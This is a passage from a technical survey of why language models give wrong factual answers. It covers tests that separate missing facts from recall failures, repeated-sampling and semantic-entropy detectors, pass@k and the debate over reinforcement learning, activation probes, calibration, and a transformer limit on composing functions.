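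Six failures with one kind of prompt don't prove that a fact is missing, because the model might still produce it in a more familiar context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test for each fact using the text from which the model probably learned it. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers use to train their models.

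One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded it, the tester supplies the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the word "bassist", and the model continues the sentence. In a variant, the same passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. The tester switches off thinking for both tasks, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it never encoded.

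Four more questions test whether the model can produce the fact without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist's name, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. Two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The models answer all four with and without thinking.

Each model answers every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers. The grade of a question *q* is the share of right answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

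$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Here $c_q$ is the number of right answers and $i_q$ the number of wrong ones. Let $E_f$ be the two tasks that include the passage for fact *f*, and $Q_f$ the four questions that don't. Then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } \exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > 0.5$$

$$f \text{ is known if } \forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact is encoded if the model succeeds at either task with the passage, but known only if the model succeeds on all four questions without the passage. The combinations give five profiles, shown here for four of the 13 models.

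| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
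| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models of late 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with it. Recall failures made up about three-quarters of the facts that GPT-5 still failed to produce with thinking, and nearly nine-tenths for Gemini 3 Pro. Smaller models more often lack the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, while recall failures rose from 13% to about 32%.

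These results don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' theorem about unseen birthdays, which concerns people who never appear in the training data. Every fact in WikiProfile comes from an encyclopedia that the models were almost certainly trained on, probably more than once. When a strong model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has usually still stored the fact, but we can't assume the same about a private individual's birthday.

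The definitions also make recall look somewhat worse than many users would find it, because a fact counts as unknown if the model fails even one of four questions. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but only about 65% in both directions. Someone who only asks the direct question, such as who the bassist is, would see about half as many recall failures as the combined figure suggests.

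### Rare facts and reverse questions

Strong models fail to recall obscure facts more often than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rarely viewed facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rarely viewed ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Researchers had generally thought that models get obscure facts wrong because they lack the capacity to store them. That explanation still fits small models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose encoding gap is much larger, but it no longer fits the strongest models, at least for obscure facts that appear on Wikipedia.

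In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described another problem, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails when asked what B is. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts in reverse than directly. The larger models could recall 40–50% of the unknown facts directly but not in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues found evidence against one explanation, that models store a fact in one direction only. If that were so, many of these "recall failures" would be failures to encode the reversed fact, and more thorough training would be the natural remedy. The researchers turned the questions into multiple choice, reasoning that reverse questions should still be harder if the reverse link were missing. The reverse questions were instead easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four, so the models could recognise an answer that they couldn't produce.

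This is decent evidence, but it depends on the wrong options being equally hard to rule out in both directions. In the Love and Money example they may not be. The reverse question is which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule that out without having stored anything about Paterson. If many reverse questions contain such giveaways, the multiple-choice results overstate what the models have stored.

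### Recall through thinking

Thinking can help a model recall a single fact, even though the question has no steps to work through. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and the Gemini models, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but that the models couldn't recall without thinking. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

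Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. One is that thinking only makes the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right. This can't explain the results for the models trained to think, because they became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts. It probably explains the results for most of the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think. They produced at least one right answer more often, but their answers were less consistent.

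The model might also infer the fact from related ones. If so, thinking should help with facts the model hasn't encoded, but it recovered only 5–20% of those. Calderon and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that thinking helps the model find what it has already stored. They acknowledge that a model lacking a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so the evidence doesn't rule out inference.

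Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models with thinking switched on and off, drawing 100 answers in each mode to each of 2,000 factual questions. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for all three models, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one of the two question sets. A model can therefore have a fact stored and still fail to give it in any of 100 answers drawn with thinking off.

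Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was equally long, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra tokens mattered. On the first set, however, the gains shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

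The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that contained the answer, switched thinking off and supplied the rest of the list. The model again answered correctly, but when they supplied meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. This example involves counting as well as recall. More convincing evidence comes from the results across both question sets, where lists of related facts with the answer removed helped considerably more than meaningless text.

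This way of remembering is risky because the model can also invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in its earlier thinking. On the harder question set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, which could explain some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question.

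A model's default way of thinking may not be the best one for recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models already trained to reason recalled more facts when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Further training with rewards for right answers also improved their recall. So a model that fails to recall a fact even with thinking may still recall it with a better prompt or better training.

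### Asking again in other words

WikiProfile requires a source passage for every fact, and a full profile of one frontier model costs about $500. Kim and colleagues propose a test that needs only a set of rewordings. In this test, which they call re-elicitation, the tester asks for the same answer again with a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting, without adding information. A check on the probability of the right answer confirmed that the rewordings contained almost no hints.

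Let *C* be the set of all conditions a tester tries for one question, including the original prompt. If the original answer is wrong, the question gets one of these labels:

$$\text{semantic illusion:}\quad \exists\, c \in C : \text{the answer is correct}$$

$$\text{expressed uncertainty:}\quad \text{no answer is correct, and } \exists\, c \in C : \text{the model signals doubt}$$

$$\text{confabulation:}\quad \forall\, c \in C : \text{the answer is wrong and shows no doubt}$$

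Semantic illusions are the recoverable errors, and confabulations are the unrecoverable ones. The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They classed 36% of the errors as confabulations because no rewording of the question corrected them. Another 62% were recoverable, and the models expressed doubt in the remaining 2%. Labels based on about ten rewordings were fairly stable, agreeing with those based on all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

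When an added instruction allowed the models to answer "I don't know", most confabulations became expressions of uncertainty, whose share rose to 32%. The recoverable share hardly changed, at 64%. This suggests that the models had some information about which answers they lacked. But it doesn't show that they would reliably abstain on those questions, because a single expression of doubt under any condition changes the label from confabulation to uncertainty.

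The new instruction may also make the model abstain on many questions it could have answered, and the stable share of recoverable errors would not reveal this. Under the definitions, one right answer makes an error recoverable, however many times the model replies "I don't know", so adding a condition can never lower the recoverable share. A developer who wants to use such an instruction would have to measure the lost answers separately.

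Kim and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict which errors can be fixed. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. The seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 3.9% of the unrecoverable ones. The gap also appeared for methods that don't reword the question, so it doesn't arise merely because the labels and the methods both use rewording.

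Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the unrecoverable errors. That is much better than the alternatives, but low for methods that should supply the missing fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often doesn't contain that fact. A label of "missing" is therefore a reason to search, but the search helps only if it finds a source that contains the fact.

### What the labels leave open

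The three tests set very different standards for deciding that a model has stored a fact.

| | HK− and HK+ | WikiProfile | Re-elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Simhi and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| Evidence that the model has the fact | Six right answers out of six | Mostly right answers in the original context | One right answer under any condition |
| Evidence that it lacks the fact | No right answer in six | Failure in context and in the questions, even with thinking | No right answer and no sign of doubt |
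| Models | Three open models, 7–9 billion weights | 13 models, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B |
| Share labelled as missing | About 30% or 62% of questions, depending on the set | 2–4% of facts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 | 36% of errors |

The shares in the last row can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different things (questions, facts and errors). The models also differ, and a 2024 model with 8 billion weights has stored far less than GPT-5. Looking at a single model doesn't solve the problem. On WikiProfile, encoding failures account for about half of the facts that Gemma 3 12B doesn't know even with thinking. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which combined this model with Llama 3.1 8B, 36% of errors were unrecoverable. Neither figure is wrong, but the first is a share of unknown facts and the second is a share of errors.

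The results on whether wording matters are also compatible, though they seem to conflict. Simhi and colleagues made models fail on facts they knew by changing the prompt, and Kim and colleagues got correct answers to most of the missed questions by rewording them. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons between wording close to the article's and everyday wording. However, they compared success rates over the whole benchmark, which stay the same if rewording loses one fact and recovers another. They also compared only two wordings and counted a question as answered only when most of the graded answers were right, whereas Kim and colleagues needed just one correct answer in a much larger set.

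A label of "missing" is always provisional. Kim and colleagues note that testing more conditions can turn an unrecoverable error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the unrecoverable share is an upper bound on the knowledge that can't be reached by asking. Between 18% and 24% of the errors they had labelled unrecoverable became recoverable as they added rewordings. The labels settle after about ten rewordings, but this shows only that more rewording won't help. They did not test letting the model think or giving it a source passage, and the work on recall suggests that both would have brought out more facts.

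Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. If a question has ten plausible answers and the model picks one at random each time, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The test would then label the error recoverable, although the model has stored nothing. For a birthday, with 365 possible dates, the chance is only about 3%. Real rewordings produce less varied answers than random guessing, so the problem is smaller than this calculation suggests, but it isn't negligible. On half of the recoverable questions, Gemma answered correctly for at most about 17% of the 30 rewordings, and Llama for at most about 13%. Unless one particular wording works every time, a success rate that low is unreliable, and the error remains a capability error for that setup. The six-out-of-six rule of Simhi and colleagues largely avoids lucky guesses, but it ignores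 facts that the model recalls only some of the time.

WikiProfile allows a subtler kind of guessing, because the roughly 100-word passage that typically precedes the missing name may narrow the possibilities enough for a model to infer a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts and switched thinking off, but a model can make simple inferences without writing out its reasoning. Some of the 95–98% may therefore reflect inference rather than stored knowledge. One way to measure this would be to run the same task on facts that arose after a model's training ended, since any success would have to come from the passage.

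None of the tests distinguishes a missing fact from a falsehood the model has learned. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong birthday, a model may repeat that date six times out of six and under every rewording. Simhi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues would both class the correct date as missing or out of reach. Adding it to the training data may not be enough, because the wrong date is still there.

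A tester can combine these methods to examine a single wrong birthday. Ten rewordings of the question take little effort, and a right answer that recurs across several of them is good evidence that the model has stored the date. If they all fail, the tester can let the model think before answering, and then give it the opening of a biography that stops just before the date. If the date still doesn't appear, it is sensible to treat it as missing from the model and rely on looking it up. Every step requires the tester to know the right date already, so these tests are useful for sorting the errors in a benchmark but not for a user who has only the model's answer.

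## What do repeated samples and internal signals say about the cause?

A user who doesn't know someone's birthday can ask the model for it ten times and see whether the answers agree. A researcher with access to the model's weights can also examine its internal activity while it answers. Neither method requires knowing the correct answer, but both measure how strongly the model favours an answer, and it can strongly favour a wrong one.

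### Patterns in repeated answers

A tester can ask a model the same question ten times, each time in a new conversation. If the wrong answers vary, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, the model is probably guessing. If the same wrong answer comes back every time, the model has probably learned a falsehood or, in a calculation, follows a faulty method, such as always dropping a carry. If nine answers are right and one is wrong, the model likely gave the wrong answer a small probability and random sampling happened to pick it. Taking the most common of several answers usually fixes this.

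Many real cases fall in between. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model that, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. A tester would need to know how often each answer appears to tell whether the model is mostly reliable on this question or is choosing between two candidates.

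*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that scattered answers show that a model is uncertain, but not why. For example, a small model that has to give a 12-digit product without intermediate steps may produce a different wrong number on every attempt, even though it isn't missing any facts.

Temperature can disguise these patterns. At temperature *T*, the software replaces each token's original probability $p_i$ with

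$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model gives the right answer to a question with a one-token answer a probability of 60%, and two wrong answers 30% and 10%, it errs on 40% of attempts at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the error rate falls to about 22%. Near zero, the model always gives the 60% answer, which is right in this case but would be wrong if the right answer were the one with 30%.

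A low temperature removes the randomness of sampling, but it also makes a guess look like a learned error. At a temperature near zero, a model that gives one date a probability of 2% and every other date less will repeat that date every time. Testers who want to tell guesses from learned errors should sample at a temperature near 1. Errors that disappear in a second run near zero came only from random sampling.

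Sampling settings matter less for Kim and colleagues' rewording test, which classifies errors by whether any rewording corrects them. When they varied the temperature and a cut-off that excludes improbable tokens, Llama 3.1 8B gave identically worded answers only 34% of the time, but the test's labels agreed 85% of the time.

### Semantic entropy

Agreement is harder to measure when a model answers in sentences, because "July 3rd" and "He was born on 3 July" mean the same thing. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, and there are *M* groups, the semantic entropy is

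$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose that a model gives these ten answers to a question about someone's birthday.

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | "3 July", "July 3rd", "He was born on 3 July", "The third of July" | 0.4 |
| 15 June | "15 June", "June 15th", "On 15 June" | 0.3 |
| 1 January | "1 January", "New Year's Day" | 0.2 |
| 9 October | "9 October" | 0.1 |

$$H = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

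The maximum semantic entropy for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.56 here. Entropy based on exact wording would be 2.30, because all ten answers are worded differently. If all ten meant 3 July, semantic entropy would be 0, even if the true date were in November.

The grouping can go wrong. Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

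Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across six models and five question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that doesn't account for meaning.

Semantic entropy has done worse in newer tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four more recent models. On question answering, semantic entropy scored only 0.59–0.66, while perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of a single answer, scored 0.67–0.76. The comparison may be a little unfair to semantic entropy, because it used five samples per question where Farquhar and colleagues used ten. But *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations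 in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) also found that a score from one answer can match methods that need several. Repeated sampling is still useful for seeing which answers a model gives, but using it to flag errors takes a lot of computation.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected errors in which a model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on the rest. Much of that gap comes from selecting errors whose samples all agreed.

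Tan and colleagues found that as models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, scattered errors became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Looking for disagreement between samples therefore catches a smaller share of a large model's errors. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers agree more than a temperature of 1 does, so some of the repeated errors may be guesses that would scatter at the higher temperature.

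Asking a second model can help, because models seldom repeat each other's errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of them.

Thinking also makes wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, drawing eight answers to each question on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with thinking on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. This makes a thinking model's errors harder to detect by looking for disagreement between samples. But the models also made far fewer errors with thinking, so agreement isn't necessarily a less reliable sign of a correct answer overall.

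Some of the apparent success of hallucination detectors comes from flagging answers that already admit doubt. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, which gave their highest average scores to responses that openly expressed uncertainty. When an instruction allowed the models to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the confident errors that no rewording could correct.

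### One right answer among many

Repeated samples can also show what a model is able to do. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. To estimate it for one problem, they draw *n* samples, count the *c* right ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all *k* samples drawn from the *n* are wrong. If two of ten samples are right, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, although a single sample is right only 20% of the time.

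Like the rewording test, pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes, so it overstates ability when guessing is easy. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$). Guessing can also succeed without listed options if the range of answers is small. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 1 whenever the model has a nonzero chance of giving the right answer.

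A high pass@k is more useful when something can pick out the right sample. A system with tests for a program or a checker for a proof can discard the failures and return a sample that passes. Without such a check, a user who sees only one answer will rarely benefit from a model that is right once in 256 attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems, and the attempts that led to right answers are made more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics before and after this training. The trained models did better with few samples, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On this evidence, the training had made existing abilities more reliable without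 adding new ones.

A reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), reproduced the crossover but disputed its interpretation. Manual inspection showed that the original model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, which inflated its pass@k. The reply proposes counting a sample as right only if its reasoning is also sound. The trained model scored highly by this standard.

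Later work has found both gains and losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the original model solves only rarely. Training uses a limited number of attempts per problem, so the rare correct ones may never be sampled and rewarded. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a small mathematics model given 256 samples per problem could no longer solve 6.3% of problems that it had solved before ordinary reinforcement learning, but could newly solve 5.4%. The losses and gains are roughly equal, given that three of the five problem sets contain only 30 problems each.

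Other papers report clear gains from training. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) trained a model on varied problems it had generated itself, which raised pass@k even at 1,024 samples. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 samples, the trained model solved 96.3% of problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this result, because specifications are much harder to guess than short numerical answers. However, the sampling excluded the least probable tokens, which may have ruled out solutions that the starting model could otherwise have produced.

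Reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of samples, but it doesn't always. When examining an error, it is useful to read the successful attempts. A sound solution that appears twice in 256 samples suggests an ability that training could make reliable, but a correct final number that follows faulty reasoning may be luck.

### Probes for right and wrong answers

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing the next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) used repeated answers to label questions as known or unknown, much as Simhi and colleagues did. Simple probes predicted the label with high accuracy, so the activations contain information about which questions the model can answer.

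Probes are now among the better detectors. In *OpenHalDet*, a probe called SAPLMA scored 0.74–0.81 on question answering, well above semantic entropy. But a probe needs labelled answers for training, and it needs access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined what such probes detect. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements, such as where a named person was born. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer, they called the error an associated hallucination, because it depended on the name. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, because the two often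 appear together in its training data. If blocking the name changed little, they called the error unassociated, as might happen when a model with no information about a Brenda Johnston names Portland as her birthplace.

The best probe for Llama scored 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from right answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The line between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, since some right answers also fall below the average, but the gap in scores is large.

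The distinction between unassociated errors (guesses) and associated errors (false associations) also matters for remedies, because teaching a model to abstain works better on guesses. After training to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

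Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 1% of answers about those with the least-viewed, so the errors that probes miss most often tend to be about famous people and places.

A second model can also help. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, Tan and colleagues found that a probe scored 0.79 on repeated errors and 0.92 on scattered ones. When they ran the same answers through another model and added a probe on that model's activations, the score on repeated errors rose to 0.87.

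### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. They found some features that were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names across sports players, films, songs and cities.

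The researchers then changed the features to see whether this affected the answers. When they strengthened the known-name feature in a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent facts. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it refused questions about people it had information about. They had found the features in the version without chat training, but changing them also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

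The unknown-name features also disrupted the parts of the model that carry facts about a name to the position where the model produces its answer. If one of these features activates on a familiar name by mistake, it could stop the model from recalling a fact it has stored.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour refusing are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. This could cause a hallucination if a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. For example, the training data may include hundreds of papers with a researcher's name but never give their birthday. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model makes up a date.

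### Certain and wrong about known facts

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used 56 ordinary-sounding prompts to measure how certain models were of their HK+ errors (wrong answers about facts they know). They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

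Between 9% and 43% of the errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. An imperfect threshold will misclassify some errors, so the researchers checked whether these were just noise. On one question set, the high-certainty errors from different groups of prompts overlapped by 13–41%, compared with 4–14% for random samples of errors. High-certainty errors therefore tend to recur on the same questions.

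High-certainty errors persisted in a larger model and after chat training. Gemma 2 27B's errors had about the same certainty as those of the 9-billion-parameter version. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

Repeated samples give limited evidence about the cause of an error. Ten identical wrong answers to one prompt look like a learned falsehood, but the model may give the right answer to a reworded question. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but poorly on these high-certainty errors. Probes did better, and a probe trained on extra examples of them did best, though it still missed many.

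### Awareness of limits

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers have reduced factual errors mostly by storing more facts in models, and much less by making models better at recognising which facts they lack. They suspect that models may never perfectly separate their true answers from their false ones.

A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28%. That share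 fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

One proposal is for models to express uncertainty, rather than either answering without qualification or refusing. A model that would often give a different date if asked again should say it is unsure. Its wording must then match its own confidence, which is easier than matching the truth because confidence can be computed from the model itself.

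One objection is that better probes may yet find a reliable signal of truth in the activations. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact, and the results on associated errors partly support that doubt, at least for current probes. Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag one uncertain date in a long answer without hedging the rest.

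The proposal does little for errors a model makes with certainty. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, accurately reporting its confidence makes the date sound more reliable. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge can fix them, but the high-certainty errors in *HACK* concern facts the models already had.

They also note that a single confidence score doesn't show why a model is uncertain, such as whether the question is ambiguous or the model is missing a fact. A user can look up the answer if the model says "I don't recall the date", but needs to rephrase the question if it says "it depends which John Smith you mean".

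## What can a model not compute without writing out steps?

Models sometimes answer a question wrongly even though it contains all the information they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

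The task is hard partly because the models receive the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. A token is an entry in the model's vocabulary and doesn't show its own spelling. A model that answers at once must have learned how many Ds each token contains, and must recall and add those numbers in a single pass. R1 avoided this by writing out the letters, which made each one a token it could check in turn, and it used 377 tokens of thinking for the eight-letter word.

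Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the model rather than its training data, assuming that V3 and R1 learned from similar text. They say the unfamiliar kind of question may also have contributed. The prompt told the models to give just the number with no commentary, so V3 had no chance to spell out the word. The comparison shows that a few written steps are enough to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that V3 would have succeeded with them, since R1 is a different model.

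### Joining two facts

Lookups are harder to do in a single pass when one depends on the result of another. Suppose a prompt contains the genealogy from Matthew's gospel, in which Abraham was the father of Isaac and Isaac was the father of Jacob, followed by the question "Who was Jacob's grandfather?" The model has to find Jacob's father, Isaac, before it can look up Isaac's father.

Mathematicians call this function composition. Composing two functions *g* and *f* means applying *g* to *x* and then *f* to the result, which gives *f*(*g*(*x*)). For a grandfather, both functions are "father of". For the birthday of Chopin's father, *g* is "father of" and *f* is "birthday of". *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) mentions a model that answered the Chopin question wrongly even though its prompt named the father and gave his date of birth.

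Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the position of every token collect information from other positions, in the form of a weighted average. A layer has several attention heads, and each computes its own average. Peng and colleagues proved that one such layer can't compose functions reliably if

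$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

The symbols are as follows.

- *n* is the number of entries in each of the two lists that describe *f* and *g* in the prompt.
- *H* is the number of attention heads in the layer.
- *d* is how many numbers each head outputs for a token.
- *p* is the precision of those numbers, in bits.

For functions and questions picked at random, the layer then gives a wrong answer with a probability of at least

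$$\frac{n \log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n \log_2 n}$$

The proof uses a story about three people. Grace knows *g*, Faye knows *f*, and Xavier has to work out *f*(*g*(*x*)). All three know *x*, but Grace and Faye can only send messages to Xavier, not to each other. Grace can send the single value *g*(*x*), such as the name of Jacob's father. Faye doesn't know that name, so her message has to let Xavier look up any name on her list. She might hold any of $n^n$ functions, and telling them all apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If her message is shorter, at least two functions produce the same bits, and Xavier can't know which answer is right when the question is about an entry where they differ.

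An attention layer has the same problem as Xavier. Each head computes a weight for every entry before the layer has identified the person whose father it must look up, and then adds the weighted entries together. Each head receives *d* sums and one total weight from Faye's list. Each of these numbers is *p* bits long, so the *H* heads together receive *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits from the list, however long it is.

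A layer in a model with 8 billion weights might have 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. Its limit is then 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The left side of the inequality passes that limit when *n* is about 5,300, because log₂ 5,300 is about 12.4. With 10,000 entries in each list, the layer must get at least 17% of questions wrong. This guaranteed minimum never exceeds a third, however long the lists are.

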